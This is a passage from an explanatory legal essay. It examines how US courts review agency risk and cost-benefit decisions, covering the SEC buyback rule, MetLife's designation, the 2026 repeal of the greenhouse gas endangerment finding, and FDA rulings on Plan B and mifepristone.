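The SEC did not reissue the rule. Over the next several years, shareholders persuaded most of the largest American companies to adopt similar arrangements, usually with the same requirement of 3 percent for three years. Hardly anyone used them, so the costs the Chamber feared and the benefits the SEC hoped for were probably both smaller than expected.

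A safety agency has some grounds for distinguishing the case because Ginsburg described the SEC's duty to consider economic effects as unique. *Prometheus* has since confirmed that agencies may make forecasts without good data. Neither point would excuse an agency that had cost figures in its record and did not use them.

### MetLife and the likelihood of distress

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The Council may place a company that is not a bank under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". MetLife, a large insurer, gave the Council more than 21,000 pages of material before it voted nine to one in December 2014 to designate the company for this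 supervision.

Judge Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, canceled the designation for three reasons:

1. The Council had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress. Its own 2012 guidance listed six subjects it would examine, and said that three of them, including a company's debt and its existing regulation, concerned vulnerability. In MetLife's case, the Council used all six only to judge what would happen if the company were already in distress.
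2. It had not shown that the consequences would be severe enough. The guidance required "significant damage on the broader economy". The Council added up what other firms had at stake, such as $30.6 billion in one kind of security, and said that they "could" suffer losses. It did not estimate the losses or subtract $48.7 billion of collateral.
3. It had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

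The first two reasons rest on *Fox*, because the Council had departed from its own guidance while insisting that nothing had changed. Collyer also thought the Council had not really made a forecast, writing that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

On appeal, the FSOC (2016) argued that the statute takes account of the inherent uncertainty of financial crises. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group, argued in a supporting brief that Congress had asked whether distress at a company could threaten the economy, not how likely the distress was. That is the more natural reading, because the statute takes distress as its starting point. But it does not answer Collyer's objection, because she held the Council to its guidance and did not decide whether the statute alone required an estimate of likelihood.

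Her ruling on cost is easier to dispute. The statute lists ten factors and adds "any other risk-related factors" that the Council "deems appropriate". Collyer applied *Michigan* to the word "appropriate". To explain how cost could be "risk-related", she pointed to MetLife's argument, which the Council had never answered, that billions of dollars in new costs might make the company more likely to fail. That is a reason to consider how cost would affect MetLife's stability, but it does not obviously require weighing every cost against every benefit. Any estimate would also have been rough, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards MetLife would have to meet.

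The government dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court ruled on these questions. The Council has changed its approach with each administration since. Its 2019 guidance called for a likelihood assessment and a cost-benefit analysis before any designation. The 2023 guidance removed the likelihood assessment, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In 2026 the Council proposed to restore both the assessment and the cost-benefit analysis. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) note that the proposal cites Collyer's opinion and the 2019 guidance.

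### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefits can still work out how large they would have to be. This is break-even analysis, and the White House budget office recommended it in *Circular A-4* (2003), its guidance on regulatory analysis. For a rule meant to prevent a disaster, the basic calculation is:

Break-even reduction in annual probability = annual cost of the rule ÷ harm if the disaster happens

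Suppose that supervising an insurer costs $500 million a year and that its collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion. Supervision pays for itself if it reduces the annual chance of collapse by at least one in 2,000. If supervision would halve that chance, the chance without supervision must be at least one in 1,000 for the benefits to cover the costs. The Council could have made a calculation like this for MetLife and then asked whether the company's debts, assets and history suggested a risk that high.

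Break-even analysis replaces a question nobody can answer precisely with one that experts may be able to answer roughly, but an agency still needs evidence. If it publishes a break-even figure of one in 1,000, it must give some reason to think that the true risk is higher and that its rule would reduce the risk by as much as it assumed. Otherwise, a court could call the figure speculation.

Break-even analysis is least useful when experts disagree about whether a rule would help at all. In 2010 American listed companies were worth more than $15 trillion. If the SEC's nomination rule had permanently raised that value by 0.01 percent, the gain would have paid for at least two years of election contests, even at the Chamber's highest figure. But Buckberg and Macey's study suggested that dissident directors reduced companies' value, and a low break-even point does not help an agency that cannot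 show that the effect is positive.

### The share-buyback rule and the demand to quantify

Courts have long accepted that some benefits cannot be expressed in money, as the Fifth Circuit did in the asbestos case. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote that opinion, returned to the subject in 2023 in another dispute between the Chamber of Commerce and the SEC.

Companies often buy back their own shares. They may do so because the shares are cheap, which is good news for investors, or because fewer shares will improve the figures that determine executives' pay. The SEC thought investors could not tell these motives apart. In May 2023 it required companies to report each day's purchases once a quarter and explain why they had made them. It said it could not quantify many of the rule's economic effects.

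In *Chamber of Com of the USA v. SEC*, Smith (2023) held that the SEC had acted arbitrarily. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit sends SEC back to cost-benefit drawing board* (2023) identifies two main failures: the SEC had not responded to the Chamber's suggestions for quantifying the rule's costs and benefits, and it had not substantiated its view that improperly motivated buybacks were a genuine problem. Debevoise (2023) reports that the court rejected a separate argument that the rule violated the First Amendment by compelling speech.

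An agency can avoid the first failure without producing a number. It may conclude that the data are too poor or that the methods do not work, but if a commenter proposes a specific method, the agency has to explain why it will not use it. This requirement is consistent with *Prometheus*, where nobody had offered the FCC better evidence. It also gives opponents of a rule an easy tactic, since suggesting a way to quantify a benefit takes much less effort than showing that it would not work.

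The second failure is more serious because it concerns whether there was a problem to regulate. The SEC could reply that it wanted the disclosures because nobody could see companies' motives. An agency that regulates to obtain information will often lack proof that the hidden problem exists. But the SEC's position would have been stronger if it had presented the rule as a way to find out how common improper buybacks were, instead of assuming they were common enough to matter.

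### Thirty days to repair a rule

On October 31, 2023, the Fifth Circuit left the SEC's buyback rule in place and gave the agency 30 days to correct its defects. The court refused the agency's request for more time, and on December 1 the SEC reported that it had not been able to make the corrections. The court vacated the rule on December 19 in *Chamber of Com. of the U.S. v. SEC* (2023). In *Share Repurchase Rule vacated*, Tonkovic (2023) quotes the judges' explanation that the rule was "no less flawed—and no less unlawful" than before, and notes that they treated vacatur as the default.

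Thirty days was probably never enough for the SEC to carry out the analysis that the court had found missing. Under *Portland Cement*, an agency that adds crucial new data usually has to let people comment on it, and comment periods alone often last 30 to 60 days. The deadline gave the SEC only enough time to add a paragraph of explanation.

### Vacatur or remand without vacatur

A court that finds a rule unlawful can vacate it, ending its legal effect, or remand it without vacatur, leaving it in force while the agency fixes it. Most courts choose between these remedies using a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1993).

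Congress had told the Commission to recover its whole budget through fees on the companies and institutions it licensed. The Commission exempted nonprofit universities, partly because they could not pass the cost on to anyone. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium, said that it could not pass the cost on either, and the Commission did not adequately explain why it treated the company differently. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless left the fees in force after weighing two factors:

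- **The seriousness of the flaw.** The court asks how much doubt there is that the agency chose correctly. Here the Commission might well be able to justify the fees with a better explanation.
- **The disruption that vacatur would cause.** The Commission would have had to refund the money, and might not have been able to collect it again under a corrected rule.

The first factor favors an agency that explained its rule badly over one that lacked legal authority, because a new explanation cannot supply a power that Congress did not grant. Courts will therefore almost always vacate a rule that fails under the major questions doctrine. An agency can more easily repair a missing reply to a comment. An agency that never made a required finding, as in Benzene, falls between these cases, because a court cannot know whether the agency could have made it.

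The second factor often protects health and safety rules. In July 2008 the D.C. Circuit found several basic legal errors in EPA's Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited pollution from power plants in 28 eastern states, and vacated it. In December the court restored the rule until EPA could replace it, because even a flawed rule would reduce pollution in the meantime. After *Michigan*, the same court left the mercury limits in force while EPA considered cost, which the agency did by April 2016. The surge in magnet cases after the Tenth Circuit canceled the first magnet rule suggests that removing a safety rule can lead to harm.

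Vacatur causes little disruption if a rule has not taken effect. The SEC had suspended its shareholder-nomination rule while the case was pending, so when Ginsburg vacated it, nobody had to change anything. An agency that voluntarily delays a rule during a lawsuit loses much of its argument that vacatur would be disruptive.

Congress can also limit the choice of remedy. The statute in MetLife's case allowed the court only to dismiss the lawsuit or order the designation rescinded, so Collyer could not have left MetLife under supervision while the Council wrote a better explanation.

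### What "set aside" means

Under the APA, a court "shall" hold unlawful and "set aside" arbitrary agency action. Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit argued in *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994) that this rules out remand without vacatur, and the plain wording supports him. Defenders of the practice answer that courts have traditionally had discretion over remedies, and that another section of the APA preserves their power to deny relief on equitable grounds (for reasons of fairness).

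Another practical objection to leaving an unlawful rule in force is that the agency has little reason to hurry, and the company that won the case must keep obeying the rule. EPA did not replace the Clean Air Interstate Rule until 2015, more than six years after the court found it unlawful. A deadline is a sensible answer, provided it gives the agency enough time to do the work.

Other critics think "set aside" gives courts a narrower power. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, suggested that the phrase may only tell a judge to disregard an unlawful rule when deciding the case at hand. The rule would still apply to everyone who had not sued. Justice Kavanaugh defended vacatur in *Corner Post* a year later. He pointed out that courts had vacated rules for decades, and that without this power, people whom a rule harms but does not directly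 regulate would often have no remedy.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a challenge to President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, six Supreme Court justices held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which forbid the government to apply a policy to anyone, including people outside the lawsuit. Vacatur is a different remedy because it cancels the rule itself instead of ordering officials not to apply it. Justice Barrett wrote in a footnote to the majority opinion that the Court was not resolving whether the APA authorizes vacatur. The decision therefore did not take away courts' power to cancel a rule nationally, but government lawyers can use its reasoning as a new argument against that power.

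If that argument succeeded, a safety rule that lost in court could bind some manufacturers and not their competitors. Trade associations would probably bring more of the lawsuits, so that a win covered all their members. The Supreme Court has already limited temporary relief to the challengers, when it suspended the ozone plan in *Ohio v. EPA*. The dispute may matter less under statutes with their own rules on judicial review. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a court "may reverse" an unlawful EPA rule. That wording weakens Randolph's objection to leaving a flawed rule in force, and it gives courts a basis for canceling one nationally that does not depend on what "set aside" means.

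## The greenhouse gas endangerment finding and its repeal

The Supreme Court forced EPA to address whether greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. EPA found in 2009 that they do, and the D.C. Circuit later upheld that finding. When EPA proposed withdrawing the finding in 2025, it challenged the science. In the final rule, which withdrew the finding in February 2026, EPA relied instead on legal arguments and a calculation that regulating American vehicles would make almost no difference to the climate.

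### Uncertainty as a reason not to decide

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set emission standards for new motor vehicles if, in the Administrator's judgment, they emit a pollutant that contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1999 private organizations asked EPA to apply this provision to greenhouse gases. EPA refused in 2003, saying that the Act did not authorize it to address global climate change, and that regulation would be unwise in any case because the science was still evolving and the President preferred other policies.

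In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against EPA, five to four. EPA had argued that Massachusetts could not sue because limits on American vehicles would not stop the sea from rising along its coast. Justice Stevens answered that agencies rarely solve a massive problem all at once and may "whittle away" at it. American transportation produced more than 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, and he called the contribution from vehicles meaningful.

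Stevens then held that greenhouse gases clearly fit the Act's definition of an air pollutant. He rejected EPA's policy reasons for not regulating them because, under the Act, the decision depended only on whether the gases contribute to dangerous air pollution. EPA could decline to decide that question on grounds of scientific uncertainty only if the uncertainty was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", and it had to say so. The Court did not decide whether EPA had to make an endangerment finding.

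Justice Scalia replied in dissent that the Act does not limit the reasons for postponing a judgment, and that EPA had in effect said the science was too uncertain. The text does leave the timing open, but on his reading an agency could avoid a mandatory duty for years by postponing the judgment that triggers it.

Justice Stevens wrote both the majority opinion in Massachusetts v. EPA and the Benzene plurality opinion. The two are consistent because OSHA had to find that a workplace was unsafe, while EPA had only to decide whether it could reasonably anticipate that emissions would endanger public health or welfare.

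### The 2009 finding and the 2012 ruling

EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009. The agency defined the air pollution as the combined atmospheric concentration of six gases, including carbon dioxide and methane. It expected climate change to bring more intense heat waves, worse ozone pollution, rising seas and damage from extreme weather. In a separate finding, it concluded that new vehicles contribute to this pollution, since the types of vehicle covered by the provision produced about 4 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions and 23 percent of U.S. emissions.

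EPA relied mainly on assessments by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the U.S. Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council rather than conducting new climate research. Each assessment covered many published studies. EPA adopted the IPCC's conclusion that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. The IPCC used "very likely" to mean a probability above 90 percent.

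Industry groups and several states sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). The challengers argued that EPA had handed its judgment to outside bodies. The court answered that agencies normally build on existing research and that EPA need not "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it considers a scientific question. EPA had also relied on the physics of how the gases trap heat, records of past climates, and computer models.

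The challengers also objected that EPA had not specified what concentration of greenhouse gases is dangerous, how fast the climate would change or how much harm would follow. The court held that the Act does not require a numerical threshold of risk. Following *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, it let EPA judge each pollutant on a sliding scale, under which more severe harms require a lower probability.

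Some challengers pointed to errors in the IPCC's work, such as a wrong figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. EPA had concluded that the errors did not affect its finding, and the court agreed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's earlier ban on foam insulation was more vulnerable to challenge because the agency's cancer estimate depended on one rat experiment.

The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the decision. The finding then supported vehicle standards under three presidential administrations, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026).

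### The Energy Department report

In August 2025 EPA proposed to rescind the finding. Most of its arguments were legal, but it also argued that the science was too unreliable to show that American vehicles endanger anyone through climate change. It based this scientific argument largely on a report that the Department of Energy had commissioned from five outside authors, known as the Climate Working Group. EPA used the report to argue that the 2009 finding's assumptions were "unduly pessimistic", that the finding ignored the benefits of a warmer climate, and that forecasts of warming were very uncertain.

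During the comment period, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, sent EPA a new report on the evidence. They concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that stronger evidence now supported it. In the same period, 85 climate scientists separately reviewed the Energy Department report and argued that many of its conclusions were unsound and misrepresented the research it cited.

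Two environmental groups also sued over how the department had run the working group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most outside advisory groups to hold open meetings, publish their records and have a balanced membership. The government claimed an exception for groups that only exchange information or review literature, but a federal court in Massachusetts rejected that claim in September 2025. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), the court ordered the department in December to release the working group's records, and in January 2026 it declared that the department had broken the rules on openness and balance.

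The court neither decided whether the report was correct nor barred EPA from using it. But relying on a report from an unlawfully run group gives challengers an additional argument, especially when the report is the agency's main reason for rejecting much larger assessments.

### The legal grounds for repeal

On February 12, 2026, EPA announced the final rule, which repealed the finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. EPA's main reason, according to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), is that the Act does not authorize vehicle standards aimed at global climate change. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey work at the Harvard program and oppose the repeal, but their *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) sets out EPA's arguments in detail and quotes the rule closely.

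EPA argued that the vehicle provision covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. Greenhouse gases act through a longer causal chain involving worldwide emissions. EPA added that the broader reading has no limit and would require it to regulate water vapor.

The words "local or regional exposure" do not appear in the provision, and the Act's definition of "welfare" includes effects on climate. EPA made nearly the same argument in 2003 and lost. It now says that *Massachusetts* settled only the meaning of "air pollutant", not of "air pollution". That distinction is hard to reconcile with the opinion, because Stevens told EPA to determine whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. EPA explained in 2009 that direct emissions of water vapor barely affect how much of it is in the atmosphere.

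In 2009 EPA first asked whether greenhouse gases from all sources were dangerous, then whether vehicles contributed to them. It now says it must ask whether a year's emissions from new American vehicles are dangerous by themselves. The statutory text favors the earlier approach, because it requires the air pollution to endanger people and the vehicles only to "contribute to" that pollution. EPA has a stronger argument that some contributions must be too small to count, because the provision does not say how large a contribution has to be.

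EPA argued that it must consider the cost and effectiveness of vehicle standards before it makes an endangerment finding. It cited *Michigan v. EPA*, the 2015 decision on mercury from power plants. But that decision depended on the word "appropriate", which is not in the endangerment test. Congress mentioned compliance costs in the next paragraph of the vehicle provision, which concerns how soon standards take effect. The D.C. Circuit relied on this structure in 2012 when it limited the finding to two scientific questions.

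EPA said that the major questions doctrine required clear authorization from Congress to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, and that Congress had not given it. Kranz and colleagues reply that EPA had relied on the doctrine's main precursor, a decision on tobacco, in *Massachusetts*, and that the Supreme Court had found that the tobacco decision did not apply. In a 2014 case about permits for factories and other buildings, the justices described adding greenhouse gases to the existing vehicle standards as a "modest step". *West Virginia v. EPA* concerned how EPA could regulate power plants, not whether greenhouse gases are dangerous.

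EPA compared its vehicle standards to the plan that the Supreme Court rejected in *West Virginia*, because both pushed an industry toward a different technology. This comparison might help a manufacturer challenge a standard that only electric cars can meet, but it does not explain why EPA had to repeal the finding or the older standards that carmakers met with gasoline engines.

Both sides also cite what Congress has done since 2009. EPA argues that lawmakers seem to want to make climate policy themselves, because Congress has mostly used subsidies and recently canceled California's stricter vehicle rules. Its critics answer that Congress knew about the finding for 17 years and never overturned it. In 2022 Congress also created a methane charge on the assumption that EPA would regulate the gas under the Clean Air Act, and in 2025 it delayed the charge for ten years but did not abolish it.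 None of this is a clear instruction from Congress, so the older decisions probably matter more.

### The futility calculation

EPA's last argument was that vehicle standards would be futile. It used climate modeling to estimate the effect of greenhouse gases from American vehicles by 2100:

| Measure | EPA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the global increase in emissions | 7 percent |
| Added global warming | 0.037°C |
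| Added rise in sea level | 1.4 centimeters |

EPA called these effects trivial. It used that conclusion to support its claim that vehicles do not contribute enough to count, and as a separate reason to repeal the standards even if the endangerment finding survived. It reasoned that "uncertain and de minimis" benefits cannot justify "certain and immense" costs.

Almost any single source of greenhouse gases is small compared with the world total. Fourteen sources that each accounted for 7 percent of the increase would together produce nearly all of it, yet EPA could dismiss each one as too small. In *Massachusetts*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a step is worthless because it is incremental. It was deciding whether the state could sue, which requires only some reduction in the risk, so EPA can argue that the passage does not control what counts as a contribution. But EPA said in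 its 2024 vehicle standards that every ton of avoided emissions has lasting benefits, and under *Fox* it needs to explain why it no longer thinks so.

The calculation also conflicts with EPA's claim that the causal links between emissions and harm are "too uncertain, conjectural, remote". Estimating the warming from one country's vehicles to a thousandth of a degree assumes that the gases cause warming and that scientists can model how much. A small temperature change does not by itself show that the standards' benefits are small, because the change affects the whole world for a long time. EPA would have to compare the value of avoiding the resulting harm with the cost of the standards.

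Challengers also object that nobody could comment on the modeling. EPA argued in its 2025 proposal that regulation would be futile, but it did the technical analyses after the comment period closed. Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) records four petitions asking EPA to reopen the rule for comment on this material. The petitioners say the final rule was not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning the public could not have anticipated it. They can also cite *Portland Cement* on the duty to disclose crucial data.

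Under the Clean Air Act, people who could not have raised an objection during the comment period must first raise it with EPA in a petition like these. A court may overturn the rule for a procedural error only if the error was serious and the rule would probably have changed significantly without it. EPA can respond that it described its legal grounds as independent and so would have repealed the finding without the modeling. That response works for the arguments about local harm and major questions, but it is much weaker for the argument about the vehicles' share, which depends on the estimates.

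### Why EPA moved from science to law

EPA wrote that its Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science but that the final rule does not rely on those concerns. In a statement reprinted in Truthout's *Health Care Professionals, Scientists and Children Sue the EPA Over Recent Move*, its press office said the agency had reevaluated the finding's legal foundation in light of later court decisions. Kranz and colleagues think EPA dropped the scientific argument because it would have been vulnerable in court.

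A repeal based on the science would probably have been vulnerable in court. Courts defer to agencies on science, but EPA would have had to explain why it now rejected factual findings that it had defended for years. It would also have had to answer the National Academies with a report by members of a group that broke federal law. A court could easily have found that EPA's explanation ran counter to the evidence, which is one of the grounds for reversal in *State Farm*.

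EPA might also have preferred the legal argument even with better scientific evidence for its position. If the courts agree that the Act does not cover greenhouse gases from vehicles, no future administration can regulate them unless Congress changes the law. If EPA had instead persuaded a court that the evidence was too weak, a later administration could have gathered more and made the finding again.

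EPA's choice to base the repeal on legal grounds, and not on its doubts about the science, has disadvantages for the agency. After *Loper Bright*, judges owe no deference to its reading of the Act. If the legal grounds fail, *Chenery* prevents its lawyers from using those doubts to defend the repeal.

The repeal also creates a risk for industry. In 2011 the Supreme Court barred certain federal lawsuits against power companies over their carbon dioxide emissions because the Clean Air Act already gave EPA the job of limiting them. If the Act does not cover greenhouse gases, that protection becomes less secure. Kranz and colleagues report that companies largely did not ask for the repeal and many worried about lawsuits and state regulation.

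The episode is good evidence that a finding based on several independent assessments is hard to overturn on factual grounds, even for an agency whose leaders want to overturn it. But few dangers have been studied as much as climate change, so a finding with less research behind it could be much easier to reverse. Strong evidence also does not protect a finding if a court decides that the agency never had the authority to make it.

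### The litigation in December 2026

The repeal took effect on April 20, 2026, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. The D.C. Circuit is handling the challenges together. The challengers include health and environmental groups, 24 states, an electric vehicle trade association and a group of young people. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join the case on EPA's side.

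In May the young people asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continued. They estimated that leaving it in force could add 942.2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide (Guillén 2026, *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*). Guillén noted that the request might bring in the Supreme Court early, to the administration's advantage. The other challengers took no position on the request.

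On July 29 some of the other challengers asked for a 30-day pause, called an abeyance, so EPA could rule on the petitions about its modeling before the parties argued the merits. EPA and the states supporting it opposed the pause.

The court denied both requests on October 5. It said the young people had not met the "stringent" requirements for suspending a rule. That ruling is a poor guide to the final result because, according to the Climate Litigation Database, their motion relied on religious freedom and the Fifth Amendment, not the main Clean Air Act arguments.

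The court also left a dispute about the administrative record to the judges who will decide the case. Some challengers say that EPA finished its response to comments after it announced the rule, and they want the earlier version added to the record. If the two versions differ on an important point, the challengers could argue that EPA gave some of its reasons after it made its decision.

The October order gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs. Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending on November 19. The Climate Litigation Database lists no briefing schedule or later ruling.

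The losing side will almost certainly ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) expect the case to reach the Court. All five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority have left the Court. In a separate opinion in a 2026 tariff case, Justice Gorsuch described the 2014 permit decision as a ruling that "air pollutant" does not include greenhouse gases. No other justice joined that opinion, and the 2014 decision distinguished *Massachusetts* without overruling it.

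## Courts and FDA safety decisions on Plan B and mifepristone

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and FDA must refuse if the manufacturer has not shown that the drug is safe when used as labeled. Missing evidence therefore counts against the manufacturer, whereas in Benzene it counted against OSHA. FDA can still lose in court for demanding too much evidence or too little. Challengers accused it of demanding too much for the emergency contraceptive Plan B, and of both errors for the abortion pill mifepristone.

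### Plan B and the youngest users

Plan B is a hormone pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy if a woman takes it within 72 hours of sex, and it works best within 24. FDA approved it in 1999 for prescription use only. Because finding a doctor takes time, 66 organizations petitioned FDA in 2001 to allow sales without a prescription at any age. The manufacturer applied for the same change in 2003. The legal question was whether people could use the pill safely and effectively by following the label.

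The manufacturer had studied how women used Plan B without a doctor's help, but only 22 of the 540 participants were 16 or younger. FDA's reviewers did not think this was a serious gap because younger users had behaved much like older ones in five other studies, which had more than 11,000 participants, about 1,000 of them under 16. FDA had also told the manufacturer in 2002 that it could extrapolate from adults. In December 2003, the agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to allow sales at any age.

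Steven Galson, the acting head of FDA's drug center, rejected the application in May 2004. He reasoned that adolescents' judgment is still developing, so data on older women could not predict how younger ones would behave. In 2006 FDA allowed sales without a prescription to women 18 and over. Its scientists had found the pill safe for 17-year-olds too, but the Commissioner said 18 was a better cutoff because age limits are hard to enforce.

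Judge Edward Korman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York set aside FDA's refusal of the petition in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009). He accepted that FDA might rationally consider how adolescents think, but found that political pressure had produced its concern in this case. Advisory committees reviewed 23 applications to end a prescription requirement between 1994 and 2004, and Plan B's was the only one FDA refused after its advisers recommended approval. Officials testified that the White House was involved and that Galson doubted he could keep his job if he disagreed. There was also evidence that the Commissioner had decided before the reviewers finished their work. Much of this evidence came from outside the administrative record, and Korman allowed it because the challengers had made a strong showing of bad faith.

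The judge was more cautious about the remedy. He wrote that FDA should decide whether children of 11 or 12 could safely take a hormonal drug without seeing a doctor, and he sent that question back to the agency. But he ordered FDA to act within 30 days to let 17-year-olds buy the pill. The agency had already found that 17-year-olds could use it safely, and a pharmacist can check an identity card for age 17 as easily as for 18.

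### The Secretary's override

By December 2011 FDA was ready to approve a single-pill version, Plan B One-Step, for sale to buyers of any age. Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered the Commissioner to refuse. She objected that the manufacturer's studies did not cover every age at which girls could buy the pill, and noted that about 10 percent of girls begin to menstruate by age 11.

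Korman, in *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), held that the refusal was arbitrary. He relied on a 1996 Supreme Court decision under which an agency may openly change a settled policy but may not depart from it irrationally. He found several departures that nobody had explained:

- FDA had told the manufacturer that it did not need a minimum number of participants aged 11 to 13. Sebelius then rejected the application because it lacked such data.
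- FDA normally relied on labels to keep children from misusing drugs. In 2007 it had approved the weight-loss drug Alli for sale without a prescription, with a label limiting it to adults, although teenagers could still buy it.
- FDA often extrapolated from adults to children. The government cited a study of 166 products to show that it had no fixed policy, but the same study found at least partial extrapolation of effectiveness data for 82.5 percent of them.

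Sebelius had also given no reason to refuse the pill to girls between 13 and 16. Korman gave FDA 30 days to allow sales to buyers of any age. The government dropped its appeal in June 2013, and FDA approved Plan B One-Step without an age limit.

For the single pill, Korman largely enforced the conclusions of FDA's own scientists. He went further on the older two-pill version. FDA argued that a study of one pill could not show whether girls would take a second one on time, and Korman rejected that argument after examining the evidence on timing himself. But he let FDA limit its approval to the single pill if it really believed the difference between the two versions mattered.

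Judge Korman's objection to political interference in the 2013 Plan B ruling is weaker since the 2019 census case, in which the Supreme Court accepted that a Cabinet secretary may overrule expert advice and may have political reasons for doing so. A better ground for the ruling is that Secretary Sebelius demanded data the FDA had said were unnecessary, without explaining why the FDA was wrong.

### How FDA loosened its rules on mifepristone

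Mifepristone blocks a hormone that a pregnancy needs to continue. The most common method of abortion in the United States combines it with a second drug, misoprostol. FDA approved mifepristone in September 2000 with unusually strict conditions. Since 2011 these conditions have formed a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety program that FDA may require when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks.

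| Year | What FDA decided |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Use up to seven weeks of pregnancy; three visits; supervision by a physician; prescribers must report serious complications |
| 2016 | Use up to ten weeks; one visit; other licensed clinicians may prescribe; prescribers must report only deaths |
| 2021 | No enforcement of in-person dispensing during the pandemic, then a decision to end the requirement |
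| 2023 | Formal end of in-person dispensing; certified pharmacies may mail the drug; prescribers still need certification and patients must sign a form |

By the end of 2022, FDA had received reports of 32 deaths among about 5.9 million mifepristone users, or roughly one in 184,000. It could not say how many of those deaths the drug had caused.

### The Texas ruling and the retracted studies

Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued in Texas in 2022, and on April 7, 2023, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk suspended FDA's original approval of mifepristone. One of his main arguments was that doctors in the American trial had used ultrasound to date each pregnancy and check that it was not growing outside the womb, but the label did not require a scan. The statute requires that a drug be tested under the conditions its label prescribes or suggests, so he concluded that FDA had lacked the necessary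 evidence. FDA had considered the point and decided that doctors could date a pregnancy in other ways.

Kacsmaryk also cited research published long after the approval. To support his finding that the doctors could sue, he cited a 2021 paper based on Medicaid records, which reported that the rate of emergency-room visits after medication abortions rose by more than 500 percent between 2002 and 2015. Some of the same researchers reported in 2022 that patients were more likely to be hospitalized if emergency staff mistook an abortion for a miscarriage. On psychological effects, he cited an analysis of 98 anonymous posts on a website about how abortion changes people. Those writers chose to post there, so their accounts cannot show how common regret is.

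In February 2024 the publisher Sage retracted the 2021 and 2022 papers. It said that the authors had not properly disclosed ties to anti-abortion organizations, that a peer reviewer had such ties too, and that independent experts had found serious errors in the methods and analysis. The authors rejected these criticisms and contested the retractions.

Even if the 2021 study had been sound, it would have been weak evidence of danger, because a patient may visit an emergency room only to ask whether her bleeding is normal. FDA also could not have considered either paper in 2000 or 2016, so neither paper could show that the agency had acted unreasonably then.

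### The Fifth Circuit and changes studied one at a time

The Fifth Circuit ruled more narrowly in August 2023. It held that the challenge to the 2000 approval was probably too late, but that the 2016 and 2021 changes were probably unlawful. Its ruling never took effect because the Supreme Court had already put the Texas order on hold.

The Fifth Circuit's main objection to the 2016 changes was that FDA had not studied them all together. The objection has some logic, because using the drug later in pregnancy makes it slightly more likely to fail and requiring fewer visits might make a failure harder to notice, so the two changes could be riskier together than either is alone. But FDA had recognized that the changes were connected, and some of its studies combined several of them. The court identified no evidence that the full combination was dangerous. It could fairly ask FDA to explain why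 its studies were enough, but under *Prometheus* it could not normally demand new ones. The court came close to designing the research itself when it required one study of every change at once.

The ruling on the 2021 decision had a firmer basis. FDA had relied partly on the small number of complications reported to it. But in 2016 it had stopped requiring prescribers to report nonfatal complications, so the small number might have reflected less reporting rather than fewer complications. FDA answered that manufacturers still had to report the complications they learned about, that it had collected 15 years of fuller reports before the change, and that it had also reviewed published studies of mailed pills. But it had acknowledged that those studies were not adequate on their own, so its decision also depended on the strength of the other evidence.

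In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ended the doctors' case without ruling on the merits. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that the doctors lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used mifepristone. Federal law already protected them from having to perform abortions against their conscience, and their other claimed injuries were too speculative.

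### Challenges to the restrictions as too strict

Other plaintiffs argue that FDA still regulates mifepristone too tightly. The REMS statute requires restrictions to be commensurate with a drug's serious risks and not to unduly burden patients' access. In 2020 a federal judge in Maryland suspended the in-person requirement because of the pandemic, but in January 2021 the Supreme Court let FDA enforce it again. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges should defer to officials with the expertise to assess public health. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that FDA had not explained why patients should risk infection to collect a pill they could take at home.

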